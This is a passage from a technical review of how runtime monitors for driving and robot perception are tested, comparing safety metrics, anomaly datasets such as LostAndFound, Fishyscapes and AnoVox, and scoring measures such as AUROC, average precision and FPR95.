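Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty and internal features are poor evidence of whether an input is unusual. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance score on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the probability that a random unusual example scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.) The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. They add that engineers often want a model to cope with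 a changed input instead of flagging it. When they trained a network to be uncertain about outliers, its accuracy on altered images fell by more than 10%.

### Model errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues conclude that testers should label the model's errors, because those are what the monitor is meant to catch. For a classifier, the tester only has to compare each prediction with the correct answer. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also uses model errors as the target, partly to avoid defining "unusual".

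Errors are harder to define for driving. A steering network is always wrong by some fraction of a degree, so the tester must choose a limit, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes. A 2° limit might count a fifth of the corridor robot's frames as errors, and a 10° limit almost none. The detector's score would change with the limit even if every alarm stayed the same. The error labels also apply to only one version of the driving model, so testers have to redo them after retraining.

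The bigger problem is that errors differ in their consequences. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, gives the example of a road-sign classifier. Reading a 30 limit as a 20 is a nuisance, while reading a stop sign as a 30 limit could kill someone. A tester who only counts errors gives both the same weight.

Many errors also never affect how the car drives. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracking software loses a detected object only after nine consecutive missed detections, and a crash takes five more. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses are 1.4 seconds of continuous failure, whereas a test that scores single frames counts every miss as an error.

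### Driving failures

A monitor's purpose is to prevent collisions, so driving failures are the most relevant target for scoring a detector. Scoring on these failures also accounts for timing, since an alarm that comes too late to stop the vehicle cannot prevent a collision.

The main objection to scoring a detector on accidents is that the score also depends on the rest of the vehicle and how it responds to the alarm. The same detector will prevent more collisions in a car with better brakes. Measuring prevented collisions requires a simulator or a test track, because a recording cannot show where the car would have gone after braking. Accidents are also rare, so a score may depend on a handful of events in which luck plays a large part. If a car swerves on an empty road, an alarm at that moment does not improve the score, although the same swerve could be fatal in traffic.

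### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues proposed three metrics that work with any of these targets. The tester first defines two returns. The safety return S adds up how safe the situation is from a given moment to the end of the test, and the mission return M adds up the vehicle's progress over the same period. For n test examples,

Safety Gain = (1/n) × Σ [ S(f, m) − S(f) ]

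Residual Hazard = (1/n) × Σ [ S(f*) − S(f, m) ]

Availability Cost = (1/n) × Σ [ M(f) − M(f, m) ]

where f is the vehicle's perception model, m the monitor and f* an imaginary perception model that makes no errors. Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard without a monitor. Availability Cost is the progress that the vehicle loses because of the monitor.

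For a test on model errors, S is 0 when there is an error and no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 when there is an alarm and no error, and 1 otherwise. Safety Gain is then the share of test examples with an error and an alarm, Residual Hazard is the share with an error and no alarm, and Availability Cost is the share with a false alarm. The earlier invented patrol of 1,000 stretches, with 16 correct alarms, 4 missed detections and 49 false alarms, would have a Safety Gain of 0.016, a Residual Hazard of 0.004 and an Availability Cost of 0.049.

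### The CARLA pedestrian test

Guerin and colleagues tested the metrics in CARLA, a driving simulator. In their scenario, a car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, finds a pedestrian in a fixed region ahead.

The monitor raises an alarm if image contrast drops too low, as in fog, or if the detected objects change implausibly between frames, for example by appearing suddenly in front of the car. Any alarm triggers an emergency stop.

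The team ran this one scene 53 times, for 220 frames each. The runs used twelve kinds of image perturbation, most at several strengths. The perturbations were smoke, sun flare, rain, altered brightness, altered contrast, random noise and six digital faults, such as shifted pixels or a missing colour channel. The team then scored the monitor in two ways.

| Scored on | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
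|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks useful when scored on model errors but poor when scored on accidents. YOLOv5 made an error in about 25% of frames, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those errors, with false alarms in only 6.5% of frames. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs (15%) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

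Availability collapsed because one alarm ends the run. A false alarm loses a single frame in the first row of the table, but every frame that follows in the second. Correct alarms lose just as many, even though YOLOv5 can make an error while nobody is in the car's path, when stopping prevents no accident. Correct and false alarms together covered about a quarter of all frames, so the first alarm usually came early in the run.

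Most of the loss comes from the rule that the car never restarts. If the car could drive on as soon as the alarm cleared, it would lose about 25% of its driving time, the share of frames with an alarm. This is a rough estimate, since a car that pauses would encounter different images afterwards. The loss from a permanent stop also depends on the length of the run. A car that stops at frame 44 loses 80% of a 220-frame run but 90% of a 440-frame run.

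The team also assumed that the car stops within one frame. This hardly affects availability, but it makes the monitor look safer than it is, because even an alarm one frame before impact counts as preventing the collision. A real car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so the true Safety Gain is probably below 0.075.

On this test, keeping the car parked in a random half of the runs would work better than using the monitor. It would avoid four of the eight accidents on average and lose only half of the driving time. The test covers one scene and about eight accidents, so it is too small to establish that the monitor is ineffective. It does show that a recall of three-quarters on model errors is little evidence of safety.

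Stopping also carried no risk in this scene, because only collisions with the pedestrian counted. In another experiment, the same team used 420 aerial images to test a monitor that vets emergency landing zones for a drone. Rejecting a good zone can be dangerous, because the drone may have no other. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the team scored each zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the zone the drone finally chose.

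One remedy is to design the alarm and the response together. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) pairs a monitor with model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller replans a short way ahead at every step. This controller can tolerate perception errors up to a stated limit. The monitor raises an alarm only when it predicts an error above that limit, so the vehicle should not have to stop for smaller ones.

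### Newer monitors under a stricter target

Two recent driving monitors show the same drop when testers rescore them. Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. The rules use factors such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict whether an object detector is likely to miss something. They tested the monitor on recorded images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes.

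When every missed object counted as an error, Safety Gain was 0.0175, Residual Hazard was 0.3968 and Availability Cost was 0.0145, so the monitor caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object. When only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead counted, Safety Gain fell to 0, Residual Hazard fell to 0.00495 and Availability Cost rose to 0.0320. The new Availability Cost is the sum of the old Safety Gain and Availability Cost, so every alarm that had been correct was now a false alarm.

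The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieved. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low Safety Gain to having already restricted the object detector to conditions in which it was reliable, which left little to gain. That is plausible, as only about 11 images contained a hazardous miss. A result of zero on so few images does not show that the monitor is useless, but it is no evidence that the monitor makes driving safer.

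The comparison with other monitors is also doubtful. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested with the same object detector on the same images, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475 in the test on all missed objects. The monitor's real advantage is that it rarely interferes. A random monitor caught some of the hazardous misses, but its Availability Cost was 0.43.

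*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) monitors Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that outputs a short written explanation of what it is about to do and then a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor passes the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane to a separate judge, usually a large language model. It raises an alarm if the explanation and the path do not match, for example if the text announces a lane change but the path stays in the lane.

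The team collected 150 pairs of explanation and path in a simulator and labelled them by hand. In a third of the pairs, the explanation was unreliable, usually because the scene did not support it. They tested the monitor on the other 100, of which 26 had a path that did not match the explanation. F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the judge. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, raised 25 alarms, 21 of them correct.

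Only nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. When the team rescored the same 25 alarms by whether the path was unsafe, 7 were correct and 18 were false, and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.41. A better judge would not help much, because even a perfect detector of mismatches would flag all 26 mismatched paths, of which only 7 were unsafe, giving an F1 of 0.40.

Mismatches are still a useful warning sign, because 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. The monitor also did better than SelfOracle, the autoencoder detector from 2019. One version of SelfOracle flagged three of the nine unsafe paths with 16 false alarms, and the other flagged none. But nine unsafe paths is a very small sample, and the researchers had removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which a car could not do on the road. They also scored recorded pairs, so no alarm changed how the car drove.

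### Combining monitors

If unusual inputs and model errors are different problems, a vehicle could have a monitor for each. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) supports this with robot experiments in which detecting unfamiliar states and predicting failures worked better together than either did alone.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for image classifiers in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They accept a prediction only if a score for the input's familiarity and a score for the answer's trustworthiness each pass their own threshold. The familiarity score helped when the unusual images were very different from the training images, but added little when they were similar. They count accepting any unusual input as a failure. This makes sense for an unknown class of object, which the classifier cannot name correctly, but the original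 objection to scoring on unusual inputs would apply again to a foggy road that the model handles well.

The most detailed test of combined monitors comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second looks for unusual levels of brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) or edge detail in the image. The third compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections in training. The monitors were scored on how well they detected model errors in a test set of 2,212 synthetic images.

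| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, about twice as many as any one caught alone. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have given a Safety Gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' 0.097. Compared with random rejection at the same rate, the monitors for the design domain and for unusual images were barely better on this test set, while the one that uses internal features caught nearly twice as many errors.

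The monitor for unusual images did much better at catching errors on corrupted images, but it also raised many false alarms. With medium defocus blur, the network made errors on 42% of the images. The monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image, including the 58% the network had handled correctly. This result would be perfect if the monitor were scored on detecting unusual inputs, since every image was blurred.

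Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use. They scored still images one at a time, so each false alarm affected only one image and no aircraft responded to it. If every alarm aborted the landing, as every alarm in the CARLA test stopped the car, false alarms would probably reduce availability much more.

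## Where do the test anomalies come from?

Anomalies are rare on the road, so testers usually have to make them or find them. They place objects in front of a real vehicle, alter ordinary images, create events in a simulator, or search existing recordings for anything unusual. The choice of method affects the score, because a detector may respond to traces the method leaves, such as the edge of a pasted object, that would never appear on a real drive.

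*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 public road datasets. In most of them, an anomaly is anything outside the 19 main classes, such as road, car and person, labelled in Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes. The datasets with real anomalies in this sense were usually very small.

### Objects staged in front of a real vehicle

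A tester who puts a crate on the road chooses the object, its position and how the vehicle approaches it, while still getting real light, shadows and sensor noise.

The first public dataset of this kind was LostAndFound, which Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Lost and Found*. They placed pallets, balls, toy cars and other lost cargo on streets and car parks around Stuttgart, and filmed them from a moving car with a pair of cameras. The dataset has 112 video sequences with 37 types of obstacle. It includes labels for every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, which outline the obstacles precisely and the free road roughly.

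Their own detector used the two camera views to test whether each patch of the image lay flat, like a road, or stood upright, like an obstacle. It could detect objects 5 cm high from 20 metres away. At about three false detections per frame, it covered around 40% of the average obstacle.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, staged obstacles on a wider range of roads in Germany and Switzerland. Their RoadObstacle21 dataset has only 327 test images, from a single camera, but 31 types of obstacle. The pixel labels are private, so developers have to submit their results for scoring. A further 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather, but the team left them out of its experiments because they differed too much from the training data. (Adverse-weather sets such as ComsAmy and ClimaOoD now address this gap.)

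The change in road surface had a large effect. One detector, which measures how unusual an image's embeddings are compared with Cityscapes, had an average precision of 62% on LostAndFound but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, where chance would give about 0.3%. LostAndFound uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes, which probably helped. The best detector on RoadObstacle21 reached 85%, and its training included images of unrelated objects as examples of anomalies.

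Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, added a laser scanner. Their car carried eight cameras and a 128-beam scanner. The scanner had twice as many beams as the one used for SemanticKITTI, the standard set of labelled laser scans, on which they trained their models. The dataset has 70 sequences with anomalies from urban and rural roads, and its labels mark each anomalous object point by point. The test and validation sets together contain 9,982 scans.

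Four people staged 68 of the dataset's 70 sequences. One drove, one placed objects such as chairs and computer monitors on a quiet road, and two watched for traffic. The other two sequences show objects that the team came across during several hours of ordinary driving, including a bucket on a highway. Labelling took an annotator about six hours per scene, or at least 420 hours for the whole dataset.

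The baseline results were poor. All the methods, three of which are shown here, used the same type of network to label laser points.

| Method | AUROC for points | Average precision for points | Objects found | False detections per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.87 | 5.2% | 17% | about 12 |
| Highest raw class score | 0.85 | 1.0% | 26% | about 90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.62 | 0.1% | 2% | about 57 |

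The last column follows from the published recall and F1 for objects. A typical scan contains around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false detections than correct ones. The networks were also often confident when wrong; one, for example, labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle.

These results cover only objects within 50 metres, although the labels extend to 150 metres. A car at 110 km/h travels 50 metres in about 1.6 seconds, so the test is of little use for judging a detector at motorway speeds.

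Staged recordings also deliberately leave out dangerous situations. Nekrasov and colleagues stopped recording and removed the object whenever another vehicle approached, so their staged sequences cannot include the hardest case, in which a car has to avoid an obstacle while other traffic blocks its way.

### Altered images

Image filters are the easiest way to create anomalies. A tester can add fog, blur or glare to any number of recorded images, set the strength exactly, and label the results automatically. However, a filter changes only the image, while real rain also makes the road slippery and can disturb a laser scanner.

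Tests differ on whether a filtered image counts as an anomaly. SelfOracle's developers wanted an alarm in bad weather. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) added artificial fog to some of its street scenes but counted the fogged pixels as normal, so a detector that responded to fog would lose marks there, though it would get credit in SelfOracle's test. The fog was meant to stop developers from finding the anomalies by comparing each test image with the Cityscapes original.

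The anomalies in Fishyscapes are objects, and the benchmark has three parts. FS Static has 1,030 Cityscapes images with pasted-in cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other things from outside the Cityscapes classes. FS Web uses new objects from the internet every three months, so that developers cannot tune a detector to a known set. The third part has 375 real images from LostAndFound with more detailed labels. All the images come from a single camera and have a label for each pixel.

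Pasting lets the tester control each object's size and position, but it can leave visible edges, or colours and sharpness that do not match the scene. In June 2019 Blum and colleagues improved the blending in FS Web by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow, and by changing how they adjusted the objects' colours. The table shows how the results changed for the best version of their own detector, which also measures how unusual an image's embeddings are.

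| Test images | Average precision | Average precision by chance | Normal pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of anomalous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects, March 2019 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| Pasted objects, June 2019 | 41.9% | 2.8% | 47.1% |
| Real objects from LostAndFound | 4.3% | 0.3% | 47.2% |

The June objects were probably not harder to detect, since every method in the comparison that did not rely on embeddings did at least as well in June as in March. Much of the March score therefore probably came from traces of the editing. The further drop on real objects is partly due to their small size, which lowers average precision even when a detector distinguishes normal from anomalous pixels equally well. The scores in the last column do not depend on size in this way, and they barely change between the June images and the real ones.

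Better blending reduces the problem but cannot rule it out. In their survey, Bogdoll and colleagues describe a useful check, which is to paste in objects from known classes as well. If the detector flags a pasted car, it is responding to the editing.

### Simulated events

In a simulator, the tester controls both the normal data and the anomalies, so no unlabelled anomaly can enter the training set by chance. The vehicle can also crash without hurting anyone.

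*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) used the CARLA simulator to produce 245,600 frames with camera images, laser scans and depth maps. The labels mark anomalies in the images, the laser scans and a three-dimensional grid, so camera and laser detectors can be compared fairly. The dataset also records the car's throttle, steering and brakes, which earlier anomaly datasets left out.

Each scenario lasts 20 seconds and takes place in one of eight simulated areas. The car follows a set route, with green lights all the way so that it reaches the anomaly in time. The anomaly is either one of 178 objects, such as an ape or an old television, or sudden braking by the car in front. The objects caused traffic jams among the other simulated cars, so the team had to reroute those cars. The rerouted cars drove slightly differently from those in the training data and needed separate labels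 so that testers could exclude them.

AnoVox tested one camera detector, RbA, and one laser detector, and both did badly. RbA had an AUROC of 0.57, and the laser detector had 0.43, which is worse than chance. RbA had done well on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, but those scores are not comparable with its AnoVox result, because AnoVox scores detectors on half-metre cubes of space instead of pixels.

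The detectors may have scored poorly partly because the same software renders the anomalies and the normal scenes, so the anomalies do not stand out by their image quality. The team also trained both detectors on just 2,975 frames, none containing anomalies, and found that larger training sets improved the results. The poor scores may therefore reflect the small training set as well as the difficulty of the test.

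A simulator takes a lot of work to set up but little to run. AnoVox uses objects collected and prepared by hand, and it includes only one kind of abnormal behaviour, sudden braking, because such scenarios take a lot of engineering. Simulated images also differ from real ones, so a good score in CARLA does not show that a detector will work on a real road.

### Rare events in recorded driving

Unplanned real events should be the most convincing test, but the tester cannot control what they contain, and finding them takes a lot of searching.

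The CODA datasets reuse existing driving recordings. For one of them, CODA-ONCE, software found clusters of laser points and discarded those that an object detector could classify. People then checked what was left, removed mistakes and added objects that the software had overlooked. The result was 1,057 images with boxes around 32 types of object. This procedure may miss the most dangerous cases. If the object detector confidently mistakes a fallen sofa for a car, the software discards the sofa, and it enters the dataset only if a person notices it. According to the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, most of the anomalies in the CODA datasets are at the side of the road, where they hardly affect the vehicle's path.

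Chan and colleagues instead collected images from the internet. Their RoadAnomaly21 dataset has 100 test images from around the world with 26 types of anomaly, including animals and unusual vehicles. People tend to share photographs of striking things, and the average anomaly covers about 4% of the image, roughly 40 times as much as the average obstacle in RoadObstacle21. In 2021 the best detector had an average precision of 86% on RoadAnomaly21, while an ensemble had 18%, slightly above the 14% expected by chance.

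For faults in motion, a rare event is something like a wheel sinking into sand. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Detecting Anomalies* (2026), Claridge, Patterson and colleagues ran a NASA test rover in the Californian desert for 30 hours. The rover mostly drove itself, with some manual interventions. They recorded 332 signals, such as motor states, joint positions and orientation, once a second. The only labels are the operators' field notes, 18 of which describe trouble such as "stuck in rocks" or "rover tipped".

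The detector was an autoencoder for short stretches of these signals. The team counted an event as detected if the anomaly score spiked within three minutes of the note. By this measure, the detector caught 5 of the 18 events, including 2 of the 13 in which the rover got stuck on an obstacle.

Some of the five may be coincidences. The detector produced 48 separate alarms over the 30 hours. If they had occurred at random times, two or three of the 18 notes would have had an alarm within three minutes.

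The labels also made the detector look worse in one case. It responded when the rover tipped over, but this counted as a miss because an operator switched the rover off straight afterwards and wrote the note about 15 minutes later. The training data may also include faults that operators overlooked, because the team treated everything more than five minutes from a note as normal. Nobody has checked how many of the remaining alarms were false.

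The same team avoided these problems by using a simulator. They changed a virtual rover's heating rates, power use or battery charging, and logged when each fault began and ended. A simple classifier trained on these labelled faults caught at least 93% of the anomalous data in every category, but only 10% to 16% of its alarms were correct. These results are not directly comparable with the autoencoder's, because the simulated faults did not involve the rover's movement.

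### Indoor datasets

Researchers who test indoors use both staged and simulated anomalies. Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) published three datasets with over 200,000 camera frames in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*. Only one of these datasets comes from a ground robot. Several members of the team also recorded the larger office patrol dataset described earlier.

| Dataset | Robot | Frames | Anomalies | AUROC |
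|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Simulated drone | 143,070 | Dust, wet ceilings, hanging roots | 0.82 |
| Factory | Real drone | 12,040 | Mist, tape stretched between walls | 0.90 |
| Corridors | Wheeled robot under remote control | 52,607 | Eight types, from screws to people | 0.74 |

The training and validation frames are all normal, and each test frame has a label for the type of anomaly it shows, if any. The AUROC figures come from an autoencoder that shrinks the whole image to 64 × 64 pixels.

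The overall scores combine very different results for different anomalies. In Corridors, the autoencoder's AUROC was 1.00 for camera defects, such as a dirty lens, 0.85 for unfamiliar floor mats, 0.67 for people, 0.48 for screws on the floor and 0.44 for hanging cables. The last two are no better than chance. Adding more dirty-lens frames to the test set would raise the overall score without any change to the detector.

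The team also tried dividing the image into patches at higher resolution. At half the original resolution or less, the best scale depended on the anomaly. The score for puddles rose from 0.63 to 0.81 with the image at a quarter of its original width and height. Mist, by contrast, scored 0.95 for the whole image but 0.10 for patches at full resolution, because a small patch of mist is smooth and easy to rebuild. At 0.10, the detector would rate nearly every misty frame as more normal than a clear one.

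All of these results may overstate performance on a moving robot, because the team left out test frames in which the anomaly was not clearly visible. A thin cable may become visible only when the robot is close to it, so the omitted frames probably include those where an early alarm would have been most useful.

### Neighbouring frames, known classes and still images

Video produces many nearly identical images. If the corridor robot records ten frames a second at 1 m/s, it moves only 10 centimetres between frames. If a tester then randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A detector can score well on such a test by memorising the building, so the score will not show how many false alarms the detector would raise in a new building.

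The remedy is to split the data by drive or by place. Pinggera and colleagues recorded their training and test sequences in different surroundings, and Claridge and colleagues kept each simulated run entirely in one set. Cai and Koutsoukos instead shuffled individual frames before dividing them between training and calibration.

Training and test sets split by place can still share types of object. Of the 35 types of object in LostAndFound's test set, 26 also appear in its training set. A detector that learns from the labelled training obstacles could recognise most of the test objects even if it is poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.

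Similar frames also make a dataset look larger than it is. Street Obstacle Sequences, another set of staged road obstacles, has 1,129 labelled frames from 20 video sequences. A detector that fails on one sequence may fail on dozens of frames for the same reason, so the uncertainty in its score is closer to that of 20 independent tests than to that of 1,129.

Another common fault is labelling objects from known classes as anomalies. LostAndFound counts children and bicycles as anomalies, even though Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. A detector that correctly treats a child as a known object is therefore marked as having missed an anomaly. Chan and colleagues removed these images and some with invalid labels, which shrank the test set by about 13%. Blum and colleagues also left out the sequences with children and bicycles.

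Some datasets deliberately treat ordinary classes as anomalies. BDD-Anomaly takes ordinary driving images, removes every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training set, and uses the removed images as the test set. Vistas-NP, the largest dataset in the 2023 survey with 11,167 test images, does the same with people. This method produces thousands of labelled examples with little effort, but it only works if the detector has never learned those classes elsewhere. A detector built on a large pretrained vision model has almost certainly seen people and bicycles. Nekrasov and colleagues point out a related problem with CODA, whose traffic cones and barriers may also appear in the training data. For their own dataset, they first checked the miscellaneous objects in the training data, then chose anomalies that did not overlap with them.

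An object from a known class can still be dangerous if it is in an unusual position. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, give the example of a fallen tree across the road. They would call it an obstacle instead of an anomaly, because trees belong to a known class, vegetation, and only the tree's position is unusual. RoadObstacle21 avoids this distinction by labelling anything that stands on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known.

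Even perfect labels cannot show what a vehicle would have done. Each RoadAnomaly21 image shows a different scene, with no earlier or later frames, so a tester cannot measure how early an alarm came or apply a detector that averages over time. Some of its anomalies are in the sky, where they may not matter to a car. STU has continuous sequences, but the driver was a person who knew about the object ahead.

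In AnoVox, the simulated car can drive into the anomaly, and the recording shows the collision. But the recorded car does not respond to alarms, so a tester would have to run the scenario again to find out whether an alarm could have prevented the crash. CARLA's built-in agent drives the car, so the dataset contains no failures of a neural driving model. For those, testers need recordings in which a neural network steers, such as the LeoRover and Udacity recordings used by Ayerdi and colleagues.

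None of the datasets in the table below covers both indoor and outdoor driving. The three indoor datasets together cover three kinds of place, but two of them use drones, so changing the place often also changes the robot and viewpoint.

| Dataset | More than one environment? | Running driving system? |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Yes: housing areas, car parks and industrial areas | No |
| Fishyscapes | Yes: city streets and the LostAndFound locations | No |
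| RoadAnomaly21 | Yes: roads around the world | No |
| RoadObstacle21 | Yes: several types of road in two countries | No |
| CODA | Yes: roads in several countries | No |
| AnoVox | Yes: eight simulated outdoor areas | Yes: CARLA's driving agent |
| STU | Yes: urban and rural roads | No: human driver |
| Tunnels | No: simulated tunnels only | No: drone images only |
| Factory | No: one test site | No: drone images only |
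| Corridors | No: one floor of a university building | No: remote control |
| Desert rover recordings | No: one desert area | Yes: with manual interventions |

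## Which metrics are used, and what does each one hide?

A metric summarises a detector's anomaly scores on a labelled dataset as one number. Safety Gain and its companion metrics do this for a detector whose threshold is already fixed. Most published comparisons instead use AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, or the false-positive rate at 95% recall, none of which depends on the threshold the vehicle would use.

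### Three metrics on ten frames

Suppose the corridor robot's detector scores ten frames, four anomalous (A) and six nominal (N).

| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | N | A | N | N | A | N | N | N |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one anomalous and one nominal frame, in which the anomalous frame scores higher. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring anomalous frames each score above all six nominal frames, the one at 0.60 scores above five, and the one at 0.30 scores above three. The total is 20 of 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

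To estimate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the tester gradually lowers the threshold and records the precision each time the detector flags another anomalous frame. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7. Their mean, 0.83, is the average precision, the usual estimate of the AUPRC.

To compute the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), the tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the anomalous frames, then measures the share of nominal frames that also trigger it. With only four anomalous frames, the detector must catch all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.30. Three of the six nominal frames score higher, so FPR95 is 50%. The lowest-scoring anomalous frame determines this result. If it had scored 0.65, FPR95 would have been 17%.

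AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without the threshold a robot needs to decide, at every frame, whether to stop or drive on. It also doesn't change when all the scores drift by the same amount. If dim evening light raises every score by 0.3, AUROC is still 0.83, but a robot with a fixed threshold of 0.45 now raises false alarms on five of the six nominal frames instead of two.

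FPR95 uses a threshold, but the tester derives it from labelled anomalies that a designer would not have in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) makes a similar objection to a leading road-obstacle benchmark, which uses the labelled test images to choose the threshold for its object scores. The paper adds that this hides when a detector's useful scores lie in a narrow range, where a slightly different threshold would change the result a lot.

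### Rare anomalies

At ten frames a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. Suppose 36 of them are anomalous and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It then raises correct alarms on about 34 frames and false ones on about 360. In general,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F],

where π is the share of anomalous frames, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Here π is 0.1% and precision is 8.7%. For half of the alarm frames to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

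AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on π. If the ten-frame example had 100 nominal frames at each nominal score, AUROC would still be 0.83 and FPR95 would still be 50%, but average precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.51. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives a simulated example with a rare positive class in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

For this reason, Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC when anomalies are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the widespread belief that it is generally the better metric in such cases. They show that

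AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t) / A(t)],

where t is the score of a random anomalous frame, E the average over those frames, F(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all frames that would trigger an alarm at that threshold. Few frames score above a high threshold, so A(t) is small there and AUPRC penalises false positives among the top scores most heavily.

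In two neighbouring pairs of the ten-frame example, a normal frame scores above an anomalous one: 0.70 against 0.60, and 0.40 against 0.30. Correcting either pair raises AUROC by 0.04, but average precision rises by 0.06 for the upper pair and only 0.02 for the lower. Yet the robot is most likely to miss the anomalous frame at 0.30. McDermott and colleagues conclude that when missed detections do more harm than false alarms, a metric should give more weight to corrections at low scores, however rare the anomalies are.

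Average precision is useful for detecting a false-alarm problem, provided the test set has a realistic share of anomalies. It is less useful for judging which of two detectors is less likely to miss a hazard.

### Frames, events, recordings and hours

The results for the hour with 36 anomalous frames can vary greatly with what the tester counts. Suppose those frames belong to three events of 12 frames each. Suppose also that the 360 false-alarm frames come in 12 three-second runs, each in a different minute, for example when sunlight falls through a window.

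| Unit | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 34 of 36 | 360 of 35,964 (1%) | 9% |
| Event | 3 of 3 | 12 | 20% |
| One-minute recording | 3 of 3 | 12 of 57 (21%) | 20% |
| One-hour recording | 1 of 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row looks perfect because the whole hour counts as one anomalous recording, in which any alarm is correct.

For someone running the robot, the most useful figure is 12 false alarms an hour, or one every five minutes. This can't be worked out from the frame-based rate of 1%, which would be the same if the 360 frames had been scattered singly, giving a false alarm every ten seconds.

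High recall per frame can also hide a missed event. If one event lasts 34 frames and another lasts two, a detector that misses the short one can still catch 94% of the frames. Counting events avoids this but requires a rule for joining frames into events. Without one, an alarm that flickers off for a single frame counts as two alarms.

Longer recordings give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of at least one in T hours is

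1 − e^(−λT).

If false alarms occur at random, at an average of 12 an hour, the chance of at least one is 18% in a one-minute recording, 86% in a ten-minute recording and almost 100% in an hour-long one. The percentage of recordings with a false alarm therefore means little unless the tester also gives the length of the recordings. Long recordings can also inflate recall, because an alarm at a random moment may count as detecting an anomaly that occurred much later.

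### Pixels and objects

Road-obstacle tests have a similar problem within a single image, where the score depends on whether pixels or objects are counted. Suppose a crate close to the car covers 9,500 pixels and five bricks further away cover 100 pixels each. A detector that finds only the crate catches 95% of the anomalous pixels but just one of the six objects.

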